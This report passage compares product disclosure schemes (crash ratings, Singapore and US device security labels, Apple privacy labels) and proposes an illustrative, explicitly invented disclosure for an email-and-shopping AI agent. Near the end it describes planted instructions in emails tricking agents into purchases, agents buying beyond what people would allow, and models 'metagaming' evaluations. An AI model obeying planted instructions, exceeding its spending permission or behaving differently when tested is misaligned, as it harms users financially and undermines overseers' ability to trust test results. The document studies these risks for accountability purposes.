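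Finally, someone has to record the harm and link it to the product. Kahane could test the scores because NHTSA keeps a national file of fatal crashes that identifies the cars and describes the drivers. NHTSA sometimes declined to publish a rating where such evidence was missing. It left rear-seat protection out of the frontal rating because early test results did not match real crashes. In 2008 it also declined to promote automatic braking and lane-keeping systems because it had too little data at the time to estimate their benefits.

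## Security labels for connected devices and privacy labels for apps

A security label on a connected device, such as a home camera or router, can become inaccurate after sale if the maker changes the software or attackers find new flaws in the existing version. Singapore's security labels expire after three years at most, while the planned American label will link to a web page that is meant to stay up to date. Apple relies on developers to fill in and update the privacy labels for their apps, and researchers have found many of those labels inaccurate.

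### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its label in October 2020. The rules, in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), set four levels. (IoT, the "internet of things", is the industry's name for connected devices.)

| Level | What the device or its maker must do | What an approved laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid a default password shared by all units, provide a way to report security flaws, and keep the software updated | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence |
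| 2 | Meet all the mandatory requirements of a European standard for connected devices | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence |
| 3 | Also meet eight requirements on how the maker designs and maintains the device | Also scans the device's software and phone app for coding errors, known flaws and malware |
| 4 | Also withstand common attacks | Also attacks the device and checks that it has the security measures the maker declared |

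The agency describes Levels 1 and 2 as based solely on the maker's declaration. The maker must support the declaration with evidence such as screenshots and process charts, which both the laboratory and the agency review, but nobody has to test the device. If a camera maker submitted a screenshot showing a different password for each unit, then shipped every camera with the password "admin", the review would probably miss it.

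The Level 3 scans take three to five working days. They can reveal that a camera uses a component with a known flaw, or that its phone app requests access to the user's calendar without needing it. Level 4 testing should take no more than 15 working days, including at least four in which the testers choose their own attacks. A device passes if they find no critical or significant vulnerabilities. The agency cautions that passing shows resistance only to well-known, straightforward attacks. It keeps one unit of each Level 4 device so that it can investigate if someone later reports a flaw.

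The label shows the level as one to four asterisks, next to a registration number. The number of asterisks reflects both how much security the scheme requires and how thoroughly outsiders have checked the device. A camera with one asterisk could be as secure as a camera with four if its maker did not apply for the further tests.

### Take-up, expiry and recognition abroad

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had received a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The IoT M2M Council's *Singapore and Japan cooperate on IoT security labelling* reports more than 1,000 applications for labels. Home routers cannot be sold in Singapore without a label, so neither figure measures how much buyers value it. The scheme is voluntary for other devices, but the government is considering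 making it compulsory for more of them, such as internet-connected cameras.

The government plans to raise the minimum for routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027. In 2025, an international operation found that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers. Level 2 adds requirements, but laboratories still won't have to test the routers.

A label is valid for as long as the maker provides security updates, up to three years. The agency's public product list shows when each product's label was issued and when it expires. For example, one TP-Link router received its label on 13 February 2026 and will lose it on 12 February 2029 unless the maker renews it.

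Singapore has recognition agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan, which spare makers some repeated assessments. The terms depend on what the other country's label covers:

| Foreign label | What Singapore accepts it as |
|---|---|
| Finland's Cybersecurity Label | Level 3 |
| South Korea's certificate, Basic level | Level 3 |
| Germany's IT Security Label | Level 2 |
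| Japan's JC-STAR, first level | Level 1, with some extra evidence |

The agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* explains that Japan's first level only partly covers one of Singapore's Level 1 requirements, so the maker of a Japanese-labelled camera has to send evidence only on that requirement. Makers of home routers and similar gateways have to send evidence on a few more. Singapore can limit the evidence it requests because both schemes divide security into separate requirements that officials can compare one by one.

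Ten countries would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair. A group of governments, the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, is considering a common approach instead. It held its fifth conference on 4 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026).

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices in March 2024. Under the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), a device either qualifies for the Cyber Trust Mark or does not. An accredited laboratory, which may belong to the manufacturer, tests the device. A private "label administrator" then decides whether the device may carry the mark.

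Next to the mark is a QR code. A shopper who scans it should see, among other things:

- whether the product still has permission to carry the mark;
- which laboratory tested it;
- how to change the default password and set the device up securely;
- whether security updates install automatically;
- the date until which the maker promises to look for critical flaws and fix them, or a warning that the maker makes no such promise.

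The makers supply this information in a common format. The FCC decided against a central database because it would be too complex and expensive, but did not want each maker to design its own page. It also decided not to list flaws that makers had not yet fixed, because the list could help attackers and discourage makers from taking part.

No product carries the mark yet. The programme's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 while the FCC was reviewing its alleged ties to China. In April 2026, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced its replacement, a nonprofit that certifies connected devices. The government will not pay ioXt for this work, and the label administrators are expected to share the costs.

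Progress resumed on 27 October, when the FCC asked for comments on how the programme should work. Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads it, hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the security requirements, test methods and public registry are still unsettled. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC is also asking what should happen when an administrator withdraws.

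The FCC also has not decided how often makers must renew the mark. A committee of companies and other interested parties recommended every five years, to limit the burden on makers. The FCC's security bureau prefers every three years because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC may also require more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. Comments are due by 23 December.

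Makers may hesitate to join even after the FCC settles these questions. The FCC regards the mark as a sign that a maker took reasonable care, but it declined to protect makers from lawsuits if someone hacks a labelled device. Wiley advises companies to weigh the marketing advantage against the legal risk of making public claims about their security.

### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to complete a privacy label when they submit a new or updated app to its App Store. The label lists the kinds of data the app collects under three headings: data used to track the user across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. The developer answers a set of questions, and Apple publishes the answers on the app's page.

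Companies write the privacy labels for their own apps, just as AI providers prepare their own documentation for the EU's AI Office. But outsiders can check parts of a label without the company's help by running the app and recording what data it sends.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for 5,102 apps in *Lalaine*. Their software ran each app, recorded the data that left the phone and inferred its purpose from where it went and which part of the app sent it. It then compared the results with the label. The researchers looked for three kinds of error. Suppose a weather app sends the user's location to an advertising company:

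- The label is incomplete if it does not mention location at all.
- It is contradictory if it lists location only as necessary for the app to work.
- It is inadequate if the app uses location for both forecasts and advertising, but the label mentions only forecasts.

Most of the apps had at least one such error, and omissions were the most common kind.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) found a much lower rate in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*. They planted 18 recognisable pieces of data on test phones, opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store and searched the apps' traffic for this data and for known tracking services. They found 276 apps, or 16%, that sent data their labels did not declare. This is a minimum, because the researchers opened each app but did not use it. They would have missed an app that sends the user's contacts only after the user taps "find friends". Xiao and colleagues'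 software used the apps' features and also checked what the data was used for, so it could find more errors.

Labels that declare no data collection deserve particular suspicion. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 apps. Among those labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained tracking software from another company, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking service as soon as they started. Some of these labels may still have been accurate under Apple's rules, because an app can contain tracking software without using all of it.

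Many errors in privacy labels are probably honest mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. They found that the developers misunderstood Apple's terms and did not always know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. A firm that builds on someone else's AI model could have the same difficulty.

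### What people say they would buy

Research on security labels for devices has mostly asked people about imaginary purchases. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 survey participants individual facts from a proposed label and asked how each affected the risk they perceived and their willingness to buy (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*). Participants generally recognised which facts meant more risk, such as the device's maker selling their data.

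But participants were not always more willing to buy the device they considered safer, because some security features seemed inconvenient to them. Even a clear label may therefore not lead people to buy the more secure product.

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, features and label. Participants preferred devices with a security label to those without one, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better features. However, participants did not have to buy the devices they chose, so the survey may overstate what they would actually pay.

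Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* Their 180 participants made choices that could have real financial consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They were still willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy. They placed the highest value on having their data stored in a form that did not identify them, and the lowest on a second login step in addition to a password, mainly because it was inconvenient. This is better evidence than an ordinary survey, but participants saw the security information as part of the study, and a shopper in a store might never look at it.

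No published study appears to have tested whether a government security label changed sales in real shops. For Apple's privacy labels, *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2021) compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which had no such labels at the time. After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% relative to its Android version, and revenue fell by 15%. The effect was stronger for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes.

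This suggests that people react to privacy labels when choosing apps. But in April 2021 Apple also began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users, which could have contributed. And if many labels are wrong, some people may have abandoned an honestly labelled app for one whose developer had declared less data collection.

### Keeping a label accurate

**Live web pages.** Unlike a printed label on a box, a web page can be updated when a product loses its certification. Developers can also change Apple's privacy labels at any time, but they rarely do. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 1.6 million apps for over a year and found that almost no developers changed a label once they had published it. Some apps may not have changed how they used data, but the researchers suspected that many developers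 filled in the label once and forgot about it. The Cyber Trust Mark's page could go out of date in the same way, except for facts that an administrator controls, such as whether the product is still certified. A short page leaves less to update, as NIST points out about model cards.

A label with an expiry date lapses if the maker does nothing, so it does not depend on the maker remembering to update it. But buyers can misunderstand the date. The FCC cites British research in which the date confused people and an Australian study in which people thought the device would stop working. The FCC therefore left the date off the Cyber Trust Mark, although makers will still have to renew their certification. Singapore avoids some of the confusion by putting the date in its online list. No study appears to have tested whether expiry dates make devices more secure.

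A security label can give the date until which the maker promises to fix security flaws. In research cited by the FCC, between 77% and 90% of participants, depending on the device, agreed that security updates were important, though this does not show that updates affect what people buy. The promise is easy to check later because anyone can see whether the updates stopped early. The FCC lets makers extend the support period but sets no minimum, so a maker can keep its promise even if the period is very short.

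**Spot checks.** The studies of Apple's labels are good evidence that outside tests can find errors that developers and Apple missed, but they do not show how many errors regular checks would prevent. That depends on how likely makers are to get caught and what the consequences are. If administrators tested a random 5% of labelled products each year, a product would have only about a 14% chance of being tested within three years. Under the FCC's rules, a maker whose product fails has 20 days to correct the problem before the product loses the mark. This is fair to a maker that made a mistake, but a dishonest one could wait until it was caught to fix the product. The FCC can also seek penalties for fraudulent use of the mark, which would be a stronger deterrent if the agency did so often enough for makers to take the threat seriously.

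## How the cases compare, and what a disclosure for an AI agent could contain

The ten cases differ most in who takes the measurement. The US road safety agency buys cars from dealers and crash-tests them, whereas Apple publishes whatever an app's developer enters in a form. Food labels and restaurant grades have separate rows in the table, as do device labels and app labels, because different people write and check them.

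| Case | Who writes it | Who defines the measure | Who verifies it | Main readers | If it is false | How it stays current | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Developer | Developer | Usually nobody | People choosing a model | No set penalty | Developer updates it at will | Downloads rose moderately after researchers added fuller cards |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company or researchers | Researchers | Researchers check completeness, not truth | Business buyers, researchers | No set penalty | New editions | Companies disclosed new facts |
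| System cards | Company | Company | Outside testers, for some parts | Deployers, researchers, regulators | California can fine large developers for some false claims | New card with each model | None measured |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | MLCommons runs the test | Non-technical buyers | MLCommons can ban systems that break its rules | New versions replace old results | None measured among buyers |
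| EU Model Documentation Form | Provider | Code of practice, without test results | AI Office, if it chooses | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Provider updates it when the model changes | None measured |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Nobody routinely | Public, watchdogs, state officials | Fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Yearly review, and a report with each new model | None measured |
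| HTI-1 label (until 28 December 2026) | Health software company | Company | Nobody repeats the tests | Hospital committees, clinicians | Company can lose certification | Company must update it | None measured |
| Food labels | Manufacturer | FDA | FDA can test products | Shoppers | FDA can act against the maker | New label when the recipe changes | 6.6% fewer calories eaten; 64% less artificial trans fat in products |
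| Restaurant grades | County inspector | County | Inspector takes the measurement | Diners | Later inspection can correct it | About two inspections a year | Revenue rose 5.7% at A restaurants; effect on illness unproven |
| Crash ratings | Road safety agency | Agency | Agency's contractors run the test | Car buyers | Makers do not supply the result | New tests for redesigned cars | Drivers of cars with better chest results had a 19% lower risk of death |
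| Device security labels (Singapore) | Maker | Government | Laboratory, with tests only at Levels 3 and 4 | Shoppers | Agency can withdraw the label | Expires within three years | Surveys and experiments only |
| App privacy labels | App developer | Apple | Nobody routinely | App users | Apple can demand a correction | Developer updates it, but rarely does | Downloads fell 14%, perhaps partly for other reasons |

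Most of the AI rows have no measured effect, mainly because the schemes are new and hardly anyone has studied them, so the gaps are not evidence that AI disclosure fails. Even for the older products, the strongest findings are about what people buy and how makers change their designs, not how many illnesses or deaths disclosure prevented.

### When an outside check improves accuracy

Disclosures in these cases tend to be more accurate when an outsider takes the measurements. Crash tests by a government agency predicted which drivers would survive real collisions, while at least 16% of the apps in one study sent data that their developers had not declared. However, cars and apps are very different products, and no study appears to have compared the same AI disclosure with and without an outside check.

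There are exceptions. Los Angeles inspectors scored restaurants themselves but still gave a suspicious number of 90s. Volkswagen's diesels passed official laboratory tests because their software detected when they were being tested. It therefore also matters whether the tester has a reason to be lenient and whether the product behaves the same way in the test as in use.

"Verified" can mean very little, because a camera can be called verified whether a laboratory reviewed the maker's screenshots or spent four days attacking the camera. A useful disclosure would name the checker and describe what it did.

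### When makers respond without attentive readers

Manufacturers removed trans fat although few shoppers study labels, and carmakers strengthened the passenger's side once it affected an award. In both cases, the maker knew how to improve the figure, and buyers could compare it with a rival's. AILuminate offers something similar, since Mistral's models scored one grade higher when they ran with a filter.

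The HTI-1 label was much less likely to produce this response because companies did not have to publish it or use the same measures. The EU form is confidential, so any pressure has to come from the AI Office. A disclosure that few users read can still work if buyers can compare the figure and the provider can improve it. But the provider will improve whatever the test measures, so the choice of test matters more than the number of readers.

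### What cars had and AI lacks

Crash ratings worked because researchers could estimate the risk of injury from a crash-test dummy's readings, a car's structure stayed the same after the test, and a national file linked deaths to particular cars.

Clinical AI comes closest to these conditions. Hospitals record which patients develop sepsis, so they can compare an alert's predictions with what happened. But the result may not hold at another hospital, and an update may change the alert.

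AILuminate has a fixed test, but nobody has converted its violation rate into a probability that someone gets hurt. Nobody has done this for most results in system cards either, and companies replace the models every few months. Model cards, the EU form and SB 53 do not prescribe a test. The Transparency Index has a fixed measure of the company's disclosure, not the product.

Records of harm are also poor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, finds that the public now knows more about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. California's yearly incident reports will be anonymous, so researchers will be unable to link incidents to models the way they linked deaths to cars.

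### One document or one per reader

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should start with the decision the reader has to make. Investors decide where to put money, while governments write and enforce rules, so one report cannot satisfy both. Benchmark results may help a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is one of Allison-Hope's consulting clients.

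Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, applies this approach to reports about whole companies. It adds no new standard, but helps companies cover AI in the financial and sustainability reports they already write. It has four parts:

- **Governance:** how the board and senior managers oversee AI.
- **Strategy:** how AI affects the company's business, and how the company's use of AI affects other people.
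- **Management:** how the company finds and deals with risks, opportunities and effects on people.
- **Metrics and targets:** how it measures progress.

The draft's main principle is materiality. A company should report a fact if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers, and should omit immaterial details because they obscure the rest. This helps prevent 200-page reports. But the company is the first to judge what is material, and it may want to leave out an embarrassing fact.

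An annex matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. Model and system cards are a primary source for four of the audiences: regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. Individual users are not among the six, which is reasonable for company reporting, but somebody else has to design the page that a user sees.

Current practice also seems to serve users worst. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of users felt that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policy specialists. The researchers recruited many of the policy specialists through personal contacts, so the figure for that group is less certain. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and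 privacy, which suggests that they mainly need the same facts presented differently.

According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), some critics of public registers of government algorithms want the registers to serve oversight bodies and watchdogs rather than citizens, who are less able to understand the details. That makes sense for a welfare algorithm that citizens cannot refuse, but less so for a shopping agent, whose user has to decide how much money it may spend.

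The provider would probably do best to keep a single set of test records and produce a version for each reader from it, since separate documents could easily contradict each other after an update. A short card suits the user. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which readers found information faster and did better on tasks with cards describing an AI system's risks and benefits than with ordinary prose.

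### Fixed metrics or fixed reporting conditions

If every provider reports the same metric from the same test, buyers can rank the products, but providers have less reason to work on anything the test leaves out. Partnership on AI also considers AI metrics to be at an early stage and many of AI's effects to be unsuited to numerical measurement. Howell and Ifayemi warn in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* that efforts to align countries' documentation rules could result in rules set at the lowest common denominator.

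The alternative is to let providers choose their tests but make them describe every test in the same way. The checklist for chemical and biological tests does this, as does the Evaluation Cards tool, which Reuel and colleagues based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 specialists. They made it useful even when some fields are empty, because developers had been slow to adopt forms that required a lot of manual work. With this approach, a buyer can see why two scores differ but may still be unable to choose between them.

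A disclosure can combine fixed metrics with fixed reporting conditions. A fixed metric suits a question every buyer would ask in the same way, such as whether an agent can exceed its spending limit. For attacks, fixed reporting conditions work better because providers would soon learn to block the attacks on a permanent list.

### Public detail or a regulator's file

Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators, especially about trade secrets and personal information. There is also good reason to withhold attack instructions. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers because both documents were public, and researchers could test Apple's labels without asking for access.

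A provider could publish every result with its test conditions and give the regulator the material that someone could misuse. It should also tell the public what kind of material it has withheld and why, as SB 53 requires.

### An agent that reads email and makes purchases

Shopping agents need this kind of disclosure soon. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks sees the agents outpacing consumer protections. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers agents more generally, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields it examined, and only four of its 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself.

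Suppose the software firm gives its email assistant a payment card, so that it can reorder printer ink or buy what a colleague requests by email. **All the figures, dates and tests below are invented.**

**User version (one page)**

> **Email and shopping assistant, version 3.1**  
> **What it can do:** read your email and buy from shops you have approved. It cannot add a shop or change your delivery address without asking you.  
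> **Spending:** it asks before any order above €50. You can make it ask every time.  
> **Mistakes:** about 2 in 100 test orders were wrong, for example in size or quantity. Check each confirmation.  
> **Tricks:** a hidden instruction in an email or shop page can make it buy something or reveal information. This happened in 2 of 100 tests when the attacker tried once, and in 15 of 100 when the attacker kept trying.  
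> **Do not use it for:** medicines, or anything you cannot return.  
> **To stop it:** press the red button. To report a purchase you did not want, press "Report".  
> **Who tested it:** an outside laboratory tested resistance to tricks, the spending limit and the stop button. We measured the mistake rate ourselves. All tests date from October 2026. This page expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if we change the AI model, its safeguards or its permissions.

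**Deployer version**

The office manager's technical staff need the records behind that page. All tests used version 3.1 with its default settings and every safeguard on. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Where no failure occurred, the table gives the highest failure rate plausible at 95% confidence.

| Measure | Test conditions | Trials | Result | Tester | Date (2026) | Update when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
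| Permissions match the user page | Inspection of the product's settings | 1 inspection | Yes; no sampling error | Outside laboratory | 5 October | A tool or permission changes |
| Orders with a wrong item, size, quantity, price or address | Ordinary tasks in copies of five shops | 1,000 orders | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | Software firm | 8 October | The model or a shop connection changes |
| Tasks with the same outcome every time | Five runs of each task | 200 tasks | 92% (87–95%) | Software firm | 9 October | The model or its settings change |
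| Genuine emailed requests completed | Requests from approved colleagues | 400 requests | 93% (90–95%) | Software firm | 9 October | The model or email filter changes |
| Attack success rate, one attempt | Known attacks in emails and shop pages | 600 scenarios | 2.0% (1.1–3.5%) | Outside laboratory | 14 October | The model or a safeguard changes, or a new kind of attack appears |
| Attack success rate, persistent attacker | Up to 20 attempts, revised after each failure | 200 scenarios | 15% of scenarios (11–21%) | Outside laboratory | 16 October | Same as above |
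| Orders above €50 without approval | Single orders, and large orders split into small ones | 3,000 attempts | None (below 0.1%) | Outside laboratory | 19 October | The payment software changes |
| Stop button fails to halt an order within five seconds | Tester presses it at random moments before payment | 300 attempts | None (below 1%) | Outside laboratory | 19 October | The payment software or interface changes |
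| Purchases that most of a panel would not have allowed without asking | 15 people judge the same imaginary cases | 300 cases | 15% (11–19%) | University team | 22 October | The model or its instructions change |
| Confirmed unwanted purchases in real use | Customer reports that the firm has investigated | 150,000 orders | 6 per 100,000 (3–11) | Software firm | November | Every month |

The row on genuine requests prevents the firm from earning a good security score with a useless product. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of defences against planted instructions, lists a shopping task in which the user asks the agent to read Alice's urgent email and do what she wants. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would resist attacks but fail this task.

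The deployer version also breaks down the results, for example by language. Six of the 100 Portuguese orders were wrong (2.8–12.5%), compared with 12 of the 900 in other languages (0.8–2.3%). An office in Lisbon should therefore run its own trial first. The agent expressed doubt before only 4 of the 18 wrong orders (9–45%), so staff cannot rely on it to warn them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the ability to recognise likely failure as a part of reliability, separate from consistency, robustness and safety.

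Other fields describe how the agent fits into the office. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an "agent card" to name the agent's owner, the tools it connects to and its level of autonomy, and to include evidence that the agent has no more access than it needs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that providers describe the attackers they considered and the conditions under which they would withdraw a release. The software firm might promise to withdraw version 3.1 if confirmed unwanted purchases exceed 20 per 100,000 in a month.

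**Regulator file**

The regulator receives both versions and the evidence needed to check them:

- the wording of every attack, with complete logs of those that worked;
- the results of every run, including those the firm did not publish, so that it cannot report only the best of several attempts;
- the exact model version, instructions, settings and test tasks, so that the regulator can repeat any row of the table;
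- a check of the automatic scoring, in which two people re-marked 200 randomly chosen results on 23 October and agreed with the program on 191 (95.5%, with an interval of 92–98%), to be repeated whenever the scoring program changes;
- the nine confirmed cases behind the November rate, with the amount each customer lost;
- the contract with the outside laboratory, including its fee and who could block publication.

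Each item carries the date, tester and update rule of the table row it supports.

The EU form, SB 53 and HTI-1 would not require the software firm to produce this file. US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A registry could receive such files, but it would need staff who could repeat the tests.

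### Fields that nobody can yet fill reliably

The confidence intervals in the table account only for random variation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents also depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and who or what judges the results. Another laboratory could choose harder shopping tasks and get a figure far outside the interval.

The attack success rate against future attackers is unknown. The 15% rate applies only to one laboratory's methods in October. A newer attack program could raise it several times over, as one did in Anthropic's tests, so the firm can report a result with its date but can't claim that the same level of protection will last.

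Rare, severe failures are also hard to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. If an agent makes a ruinous purchase once in 50,000 orders, a test of 1,000 orders has only about a 2% chance of including one. Testers can look for such failures deliberately, but this doesn't tell them how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

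No panel can settle which purchases the agent should make without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to act as shoppers and choose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". The 16 AI models in the study often went further than these people would have allowed, sometimes after noting that important product information was missing. The people also disagreed with each other. A simple program could learn much of one person's limit from 30 to 40 of their decisions, but what it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels. The 15% in the table reflects a panel's majority view, so it may be wrong for a particular customer.

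An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "metagaming", which is when a model takes the test or its scoring into account. Records from real use help, but the firm learns of an unwanted purchase only if a customer notices and reports it, so the true rate could be well above 6 per 100,000.

Finally, the software firm may not know when to update the page, because it controls its own filter and payment software but rents the language model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* points out that a company often controls only part of the agent it sells. A firm could check the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but that log covers changes to the card and does not commit OpenAI to announcing every change to the model. The firm would need that commitment in its contract.

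For fields like these, the form should let the provider answer "no reliable method" and describe any partial evidence, instead of leaving the field blank.
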